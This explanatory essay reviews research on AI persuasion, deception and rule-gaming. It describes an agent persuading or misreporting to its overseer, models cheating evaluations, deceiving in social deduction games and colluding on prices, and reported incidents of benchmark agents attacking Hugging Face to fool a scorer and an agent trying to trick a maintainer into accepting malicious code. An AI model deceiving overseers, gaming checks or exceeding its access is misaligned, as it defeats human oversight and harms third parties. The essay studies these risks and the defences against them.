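The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which wasn't statistically significant.

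The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI can fit far more arguments into a conversation than a champion debater can, but the experiment gives no sign that it picks better ones.

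Speed is an advantage in text chat, as it is in timed chess. But the AI hasn't shown that it could outdo the best human teams with AI tools. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers had the debaters write their replies alone and didn't let them paste in text or type while waiting for an answer. Three debaters with prepared arguments or their own chatbot could have replied much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

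Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Getting people to act

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. Another preprint, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and gave their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

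Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. It increased signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model combine all the others increased it by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment, but with only 15 conditions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. In their exploratory analysis, the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition but mostly won signatures from people who already did, which could plausibly explain a gap between the two effects.

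A companion to the debaters' experiment tested persuasion in charitable giving. Eighteen professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p.

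A threefold advantage over professionals is impressive, but the conditions favoured the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The canvassers had to use text chat, though presumably most of their experience came from speaking to people. The stakes were also tiny. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

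### Acting against one's own interest

Few people who give away 50p would say that it harmed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns harder cases, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes as "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A full test would need skilled human persuaders, ideally working in teams, and targets with something to lose.

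In the closest experiment, the people being persuaded had something to lose, but the persuaders were not trained. In the preprint *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly, each with two possible answers. While answering, some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

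When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. These figures overstate the effect of both, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy averaged 70.2% for people working alone, 62.4% with misleading advice from a human and 55.1% with misleading advice from Claude, so Claude reduced it by about twice as much. In a later test, another model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more effectively than humans did, although the human results used for comparison came from the earlier experiment.

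Quiz takers who followed bad advice lost money, but they thought the answer was right and didn't know they were acting against their interest. Getting someone to believe something false about Australian geography is easier than getting them to hand over their savings when they understand the risk. The human persuaders were also ordinary online workers, who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

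Other researchers have come closer to testing harmful choices by using hypothetical decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss such decisions with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had a hidden aim of steering people towards a bad option. In financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with these assistants. With a neutral assistant, they did so 28% of the time according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract. The study had no human persuaders to compare with the AI.

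Ethics rules make a direct test difficult. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about policy, finance and health. Participants committed real money, but the researchers kept the potential harm low because they couldn't justify seriously harming volunteers. They found that the model could change beliefs and behaviour, and that using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently predict success. They compared the AI with static information cards, so the results can't show whether a trained human would have done better.

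| Experiment | Human persuaders | What the target did | Against the target's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Champion debaters, canvassers and others | Stated an opinion | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Professional canvassers | Gave away part of £1 | It cost money, for a good cause |
| Liu and colleagues | Paid but untrained | Gave a wrong answer and lost a reward | Yes, but unknowingly |
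| Sabour and colleagues | None | Made an imaginary choice | It would have been |
| Akbulut and colleagues | None | Made a small monetary commitment | Only mildly, if at all |

None of these experiments refutes the prediction, because none combines expert human persuaders with targets who stand to lose something that matters to them. How close they come to refuting it depends on what counts as acting against one's interest. If being tricked into a mistake counts, Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, and a refutation would mainly require better human persuaders. If the person has to know that the action will hurt them, the prediction is almost untested.

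The reasoning behind the prediction now looks weaker than it did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a machine's speed is decisive in chess, and the AI's lead over champion debaters in text persuasion seems to come almost entirely from speed. Trained humans are evidently not close to the limit of persuasion in a fifteen-minute chat about policy. They could still be close to it when the target has a strong reason to say no, because extra arguments may have little effect on someone unwilling to be convinced.

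### Persuading an overseer

Suppose the supplier's negotiating agent asks a manager for permission to sign contracts worth more than £100,000 without approval. Unlike the participants in these experiments, the manager has been warned that the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal. The manager also has colleagues to consult, a procedure to follow and a week to decide, and the job includes refusing requests that don't meet the company's rules.

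A warning's value depends on its content, and merely knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to offer little protection. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who faced GPT-4 identified it as an AI about three times out of four, and people who believed they were debating an AI tended to agree with their opponent more. They may have inferred that it was an AI because its arguments were good. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues told people that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but Claude still misled many of them.

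Catching the AI in an error seems to help more. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question. After people firmly rejected one of its wrong answers, they went along with it 61% of the time, down from 73%. A manager who has seen the agent argue confidently for something false would probably be more suspicious of its next request.

Waiting before deciding helps the manager because much of the AI's effect on opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments with UK adults, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the later experiments only a small part of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. But an approval stays in effect after the belief behind it fades. If the manager raises the limit during the conversation and has doubts a month later, the agent may already have signed the contracts.

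How much protection colleagues provide depends on how their decisions are combined. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of persuading any one manager, and three managers decide independently. If all three must approve the request, the agent's chance of success is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If any one of them can approve it, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The 0.8% figure is too low if all three read the same message, because an argument that fools one of them is likely to fool the others.

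A procedure can also remove the AI's advantage over the debaters. If the company accepts only short written requests and checks each claim, the agent can't win by making 37 claims in 15 minutes. Checking matters because readers are bad at spotting falsehoods unaided. In the experiments with debaters, how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false. However, even with short, slow messages, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

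The biggest difference between a manager and an experimental participant may be that the manager has a duty to refuse. A manager who breaks the rules could lose their job, while someone who has agreed to chat about a petition loses little by signing it. The petition results are also somewhat reassuring, because the AI mainly influenced the actions of people who were already sympathetic. They are less reassuring about a manager who is tired of approving contracts and would like the agent to handle them, since the agent only has to give that manager a reason to do what they already want.

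Overseers also deal with the same system for months, which could strengthen its influence over them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on romance scams, in which the persuader builds an emotional relationship before asking for anything. People trusted an AI agent posing as a human more than a human operator, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. The manager would know that the agent is an AI, but could still trust it because of its record. In the quiz, people took Claude's advice 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer, with no significant decline over the ten questions. A manager who has approved 500 sensible requests from the agent will have had little practice at doubting it.

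## Deception and concealment

A manager with little practice at doubting the agent is also easy to deceive. Suppose the agent reports that a customer refused to pay more than £95,000, when the agent never asked for more. If the manager believes the report, the agent avoids criticism for a poor deal.

Deception means causing a false belief because that belief serves one's aim. An agent that misreads a customer's email and passes the error on to a manager causes a false belief but doesn't deceive the manager. Language models often state falsehoods by mistake, so a count of false statements doesn't measure deception.

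A deceiver doesn't have to say anything false, either. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally stating something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. The agent could truthfully report that the customer seemed happy with £95,000 and let the manager assume that the agent had asked for more. Concealment often preserves an existing false belief, as when the agent leaves a lost customer out of its monthly report.

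### Skill and tendency

An agent's skill at deception is how often it succeeds when it tries to deceive, and its tendency to deceive is how often it tries. An agent can have one without the other: a champion poker player may be honest away from the table, while a toddler may lie readily but badly.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how readily it deceives. *DecepEval* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates although their capability scores differed. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models when the test encouraged deception. OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal tests reportedly found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of its own actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over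 safety concerns*). Those test results are evidence about the model's tendency to deceive, not its skill at deceiving.

Many experiments give a model a goal that calls for deception and test whether it can work out what to do. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that success in such a test doesn't show that the model would have adopted a deceptive goal by itself.

An overseer needs to know both how often an agent tries to deceive and how often it succeeds. Suppose one agent tries to deceive its managers in 10% of its reports and succeeds a fifth of the time, while another tries in 1% and succeeds nine times out of ten. Per thousand reports, the first agent succeeds 20 times and the second 9 times. But the managers catch the first agent 80 times and will soon replace it, while they catch the second only once and may take that for an honest mistake.

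### What the skill requires

A deceiver needs a model of what the other party believes, knowledge of what they can observe, and a story that stays consistent as it grows. Psychologists treat deception as a sign of the ability to model others' beliefs, because planting a false belief requires understanding that others can hold one. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a version of GPT-3 failed at deception even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 could deceive.

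A player in a game of Werewolf can meet some of these requirements while failing others. A few players are secretly wolves, who choose a victim each night. The rest are villagers, and each day everyone discusses who the wolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a game in which nobody died on the first night. The model Kimi-K2, playing a wolf, tried to sound analytical by asking why the wolves had chosen a quiet player like Alice. Alice pointed out that nobody had announced the target. Only the wolves and the Witch, a villager who can save the victim, knew who it was.

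Kimi-K2 had lost track of what the other players could observe, but it handled the recovery much better. It claimed to be the Witch and said it had saved Alice, which explained how it knew. It reasoned privately that the real Witch might stay silent to avoid becoming a target. Many players believed the claim, but the real Witch knew it was false and eventually poisoned Kimi-K2.

### Bluffing without a theory of minds

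Some deception requires much less. Suppose two poker players have £100 in the pot and one bet left to make. The bettor's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor puts in another £100. If the opponent calls, the opponent wins £200 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses £100 against a strong hand. When a share *b* of such bets are bluffs, calling is worth on average

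$$200b - 100(1-b) = 300b - 100$$

This is zero when *b* is one third. For a bet of size *B* into a pot of size *P*, the same reasoning gives

$$b = \frac{B}{P + 2B}$$

so a bet of half the pot should be a bluff a quarter of the time.

When the pot and the bet are both £100 and one bet in three is a bluff, the bettor gains an average of £100 per bet whether the opponent calls or folds, so the opponent has no reason to prefer either. The opponent does best to always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than this, and to always call if the bettor bluffs more often. Against an opponent who always folds, 20 strong hands would earn £2,000. Adding 10 bluffs raises this to £3,000, and the opponent cannot reduce that on average by calling.

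A program can follow this bluffing rule with a random number generator, without modeling its opponent's beliefs. Even if the caller knows the rule and works out that a strong hand is twice as likely as a bluff, they can't tell which one they are facing.

The calculation works because the rules of poker determine what the caller can find out. No such rules protect a supplier who invents a rival customer willing to pay £115,000, because the real customer can ask around, demand proof, or discover the truth next year and remember it.

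### Cicero

Diplomacy is closer to that situation. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate privately and then submit their moves. No promise is binding. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so most alliances end in betrayal.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's program Cicero, which combines a planner with a language model that negotiates in English. According to Meta, Cicero scored more than double the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

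*AI Deception* (2023) argues that Cicero succeeded at the game Diplomacy partly by deceiving people. In one game, playing as France, it allegedly made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It also posed as a human with a girlfriend, which may have made another player trust it more.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured deception in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew they were facing a bot. The study used software to extract promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the players' moves.

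| Measure | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to humans that contained a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts to persuade humans that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often. It was also half as persuasive. These rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. The software also missed vaguer deceptions, such as agreeing to an alliance in bad faith.

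Neither side's evidence settles whether Cicero deceived deliberately. Its language model writes messages to match the moves it currently plans, so a broken promise may reflect a later change of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the ally with a false belief. By the definition used here, it is deception only if Cicero stayed silent because the ally's mistake was useful. To find out whether Cicero meant a promise, one would have to compare it with Cicero's plan at the time, but Wongkamjan and colleagues compared promises with final moves. Cicero's remark about a girlfriend may have imitated how human players chat, with no strategic purpose.

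Deception doesn't explain Cicero's success. Cicero was clearly better at tactics than the people it played, but worse at lying. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games against people. It would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally strong, because it filled 99 of the 168 seats.

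### Language models in social deduction games

Cicero is an old, specialised system. Researchers now mostly study deception by having general language models play social deduction games, in which a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out. In Among Us, crewmates complete tasks around a map while impostors kill them and try to look innocent at meetings.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave 18 models the rules of Among Us, with no advice on how to deceive, and ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. Each model received separate Elo ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the others, but small models were about as good as leading ones at being crewmates. They conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection.

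That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI to catch deceptive AI, but the game's format may explain part of the gap. The game assigned models to seats at random, so a model that was good at spotting impostors won or lost with four crewmates who might ignore it, whereas an impostor had only one partner. Impostors could also win by killing efficiently or by surviving until time ran out, which takes little skill at lying.

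Foaster avoided the problem of mixed teams by having one model play all the wolves and another all the villagers. GPT-5 came first among seven models in 2025 and controlled games over several game days. Several others could swing a single vote but rarely kept a deception going into the second day. Each pair of models played only ten matches, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the difficulty of sustaining a deception fits what happened to Kimi-K2.

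When models deceive, they don't always lie. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role. Another model classified 91% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, and only 2% as outright falsehoods. Equivocation rose as more players were ejected but had no reliable connection with winning. The results cover a single weak model, and they probably understate concealment, because the classifier could not label information that players left out.

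Evidence on how well models detect deception is mixed. In 100 games of Werewolf in *WOLF* (2025), the wolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The other models caught about 48% of deceptive statements, and about 72% of their accusations were correct. Lies of omission went undetected for longer than fabrications. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 Chinese games played by 12 models and found that wolves expressed both certainty and doubt more often than villagers did. Five models that judged a shared set of statements were right 61% to 70% of the time, but they were judging role-related language, and nobody checked which statements were lies.

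*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares 35 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, played by language models with games played by people. The secret mafia members were harder to identify from the transcripts when models played them, and the paper suggests that models are better than humans at this kind of deception. But models also played the innocent roles in one set of games, and people played them in the other. If innocent models sound evasive, or if all models sound alike, the mafia members will be hard to identify even if they lie badly. A better test would put humans and models in the same games and compare how long each survives as mafia.

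### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies, so a deceiver doesn't need much skill to fool them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. An ordinary person therefore gets away with more than half of their lies in a brief encounter, so an AI that fooled strangers 60% of the time would be unremarkable.

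Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found experienced judges no better at detecting lies than inexperienced ones, and that the best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) says people may fail because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give off few reliable ones. If reliable cues are scarce, an overseer should spend less time training managers to read the agent's tone and more time checking its claims.

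The experiments usually include equal numbers of lies and truths, so they overstate how often a suspicion would be right when lies are rare. If 50 of the agent's 1,000 reports are deceptive and its managers judge the reports as well as the average participant did, they will suspect about 24 of the deceptive reports and about 370 of the honest ones. Only 6% of their suspicions will be right, so they will probably stop acting on them.

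Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Diplomacy players rarely detected other humans' lies, even though they expect betrayal. Senders had admitted to lying in 45 messages. Players marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, but these included only five of the 45. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

### Deceiving an organisation

These low scores come from people who had little time, no records and nobody to consult. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges knew the speaker or had training or systematic aids. An organisation can wait, look things up and ask someone else, so deceiving it is a different task.

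If an agent falsely tells a manager that a customer refused to pay more than £95,000, the manager has perhaps an even chance of noticing anything wrong. But the claim stays on file, where someone can later compare it with the customer's emails, the software's logs or a remark at next year's renewal. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone does this, the lie has only an 8% chance of going undetected for two years (0.9<sup>24</sup>). The chance is higher if the records all come from the agent, because they will then tend to agree.

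Staying consistent also gets harder as the audience grows, because listeners can compare what they were told. Twelve people can do this in 66 different pairs. A language model might handle this better than a human liar, since it can reread everything it has written, but it would still need to know what each of the 12 had learned elsewhere. Comparing accounts already works in games. Kelly notes that the leading Werewolf models on Kaggle Game Arena spot players whose public claims don't match their votes.

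An organisation benefits from its records only if somebody reads them together. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulated long series of connected tasks in which 11 leading models reported to an AI supervisor. Some models that appeared honest in short tests deceived the supervisor over the longer series. Their deception often grew in small steps, and it was visible only to someone who read the whole history. A manager who judges each report separately is in much the same position as Bond and DePaulo's participants.

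Being caught in a lie is also more expensive in business than in poker, where a player caught bluffing loses one bet. Suppose a false report gains the agent's side £10,000, but being caught would end a business relationship worth £2 million. The lie pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.5%. Human fraudsters sometimes run that risk and succeed for years, so a superhuman deceiver would have to outdo them. No experiment has yet compared how well an AI and skilled human deceivers can deceive a real organisation that keeps records. The possible loss also deters only an agent that cares about the relationship, and an agent that expected to be replaced next month might not.

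Overseers can also look for evidence of deception in a model's internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4 model as it acted honestly or dishonestly in other settings. When they applied one of these probes to the game Among Us, it ranked a random deceptive action above a random honest one 99% of the time. This is far better than people do by listening. However, impostors in the game are told their role, so the probe may partly have been detecting that knowledge. An agent that gradually became deceptive at work would not have been told to deceive, and might be harder to detect.

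## Exploiting gaps in rules and institutions

An agent that exploits a gap in the rules may not have to deceive anyone. Suppose the supplier's managers want customers to get help quickly, so they judge the negotiating agent by how fast it replies to emails. The agent could answer every email within a second by thanking the customer for getting in touch. It would score well without saying anything false, but customers would wait as long as before for real help.

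This is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its task but not the intent. The managers track reply time because it is easy to measure, whereas they would have to read every exchange to find out whether the agent had helped. Among human clerks, those who reply quickly usually help as well. But some behaviour improves the measure without serving its purpose, and an agent that tries enough different things will probably find it.

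### How a wide search finds gaps

Suppose that one idea in 10,000 satisfies a rule, defeats its purpose and pays better than doing the job properly. If *p* is that proportion and an agent considers *n* independent ideas, its chance of finding at least one gap is

$$P(\text{gap}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one in 10,000 ideas reveals a gap in the rules, a human adviser who considers 50 ideas has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. An AI that considers 100,000 ideas of the same quality is almost certain to find a gap, and would find ten on average.

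The AI needs some way to tell which ideas work. In a simulation, it can try them all and look at the score. The Broodle's *The age of AI hacking is closer than you think* points out that most known examples of this behaviour come from simulated environments, where developers have specified every rule.

A system can also game a task that it understands. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *June–August 2025 progress report* that models cheated in its evaluations even though they were aware that users didn't want this. Explaining the task's purpose more clearly might not have stopped them.

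### Tax codes and other human rules

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier extended this idea from computer systems to human institutions. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended use of a system that subverts the rules at the expense of some other part of the system. This definition covers the work of tax accountants. It also covers the ice hockey player who first curved his stick to lift the puck more easily, an example from *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022). Players still use curved sticks, so a hack can become an accepted part of a sport.

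Schneier argues that even the best rules are incomplete or inconsistent, because their designers can't think of everything. In a summary of the essay for the Belfer Center, he sees no reason why developers couldn't train an AI on the world's tax laws, government opinions and court rulings, or on the rules of financial markets, legislatures and elections. In *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (Schneier on Security, 2021), he expects that AI could cut work that takes people months or years to days or even seconds.

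The Broodle's essay is more cautious about law. Tax codes consist largely of formulas, which suits a computer, but all law contains some ambiguity that is hard to translate into code. The essay therefore predicts that tax lawyers will stay fully employed for the foreseeable future. However, its example of a language model is GPT-3. Models can now work directly with the text of a statute, so the difficulty of translating law into code is a smaller obstacle.

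Ambiguity in the rules still makes loopholes harder to search for. Whether a tax scheme works depends on how an official or a judge will read the law, and an agent can't get a ruling on each of 100,000 schemes. It could list many schemes that look lawful without knowing which would survive a challenge. Schneier's tax example is a plausible prediction but still a thought experiment.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

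The evidence about pricing is much better, because researchers can see immediately what a pricing decision earned in a simulated market. Competition law mainly forbids firms from agreeing to keep prices high. If two firms keep prices high without an agreement, customers pay just as much, but regulators have a harder case to make.

Economists knew before language models that pricing programs could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple programs learned to do this by trial and error. But those programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

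*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would do the same without special training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each could see both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

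Customers in the simulation followed a formula. With the currency scaled so that each unit costs 1 to make, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units when the two firms charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
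|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single period | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains 7.5 in that period. If the rival responds with a price war that takes both firms back to the equilibrium, the first firm loses 11.4 in every period of the war. So two firms that care about the future can both do well by keeping prices high, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

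Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, which differed in only a few lines. One set repeated that the agent should protect profits. The other encouraged it to try aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to those of a monopolist.

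The agents' notes suggest one reason, since most notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its prices again. Its prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so trying to avoid a price war probably explains only part of the result.

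The agents also retaliated only mildly. Under the first set of instructions, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the agent's next price. If agents responded as mildly to larger cuts, a rival could profitably undercut them for a long time, exploiting a weakness much as Wang and colleagues' adversary did to beat KataGo. The data cover only the price cuts that happened, so whether this would work is unknown. Still, near-monopoly profits against a similar agent are weak evidence of skill against a hostile one.

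Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, for firms that use different pricing agents, and for auctions. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Human managers keep prices high too. In a study they discuss, managers with high cognitive skills favoured high prices, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and earned less.

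The simulation used a formula to represent customers, who could respond to high prices by buying less but couldn't complain to a regulator or invite a third firm into the market. To stay as profitable, pricing agents in a real market would have to withstand these responses too.

### How institutions close gaps

When a company uses a loophole in a tax law, the tax authority can argue in court that the scheme follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. A computer game, by contrast, awards points however the player got them. Many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an artificial arrangement even if no specific rule forbids it. Such a rule is a powerful defence against a wide search for loopholes, because it can cover gaps that nobody had thought of.

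Legislators can also amend the law, and large gains tend to attract their attention. The value of a loophole therefore depends on how long it lasts. If it earns *g* a month, and the authorities don't reclaim the money, it is worth

$$G = g\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}})$$

A loophole that earns a company £1 million a month will earn it £24 million if the authorities take 6 months to notice it and another 18 to close it. If they noticed it immediately, the company would still earn £18 million. If a court orders the company to pay everything back, it earns nothing and has legal bills to pay.

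Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports Schneier's view that software companies can close gaps quickly by releasing new code, while human systems change much more slowly. The number of gaps also matters. A legislature that can close 20 loopholes a year keeps up if accountants find 15, but if AI systems find 300, the backlog grows by 280 a year. Courts that interpret laws by their purpose would reject some schemes that exploit these loopholes, but each case needs a hearing.

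Schneier also sees a defensive use for the same technology. A government could have an AI search a new law for loopholes before passing it, when closing one takes only a change to the draft. This would help more with honest mistakes than with loopholes that survive because the people who profit from them lobby to keep them.

Collusion by pricing agents is harder to notice than a spectacular tax scheme because the harm may be a slightly higher price for everyone. Even the firms using the agents may not know about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't. But regulators don't have to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote US Justice Department official Daniel Glad as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

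### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents exploited gaps in a real institution's systems. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher.

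The agents appeared to be trying to cheat on the benchmark. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, they found a general way to produce correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods too. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many had several reasons.

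| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the AI agents that helped with their analysis were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. Still, the preference for information about the scorer is so common that moderate errors wouldn't change the finding.

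The agents were wrong about the scorer, and hundreds of them spent days trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. OpenAI hadn't set the scorer up to check how they got their answers, so they could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

Nobody noticed the attack in time to prevent it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The attack grew rapidly on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped running by then, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, so the lockout was only partly responsible for ending the attack.

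### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

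In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive a volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Unlike most participants in the persuasion experiments, a maintainer is expected to refuse bad requests.

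The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Nearly all the delay was in noticing the activity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

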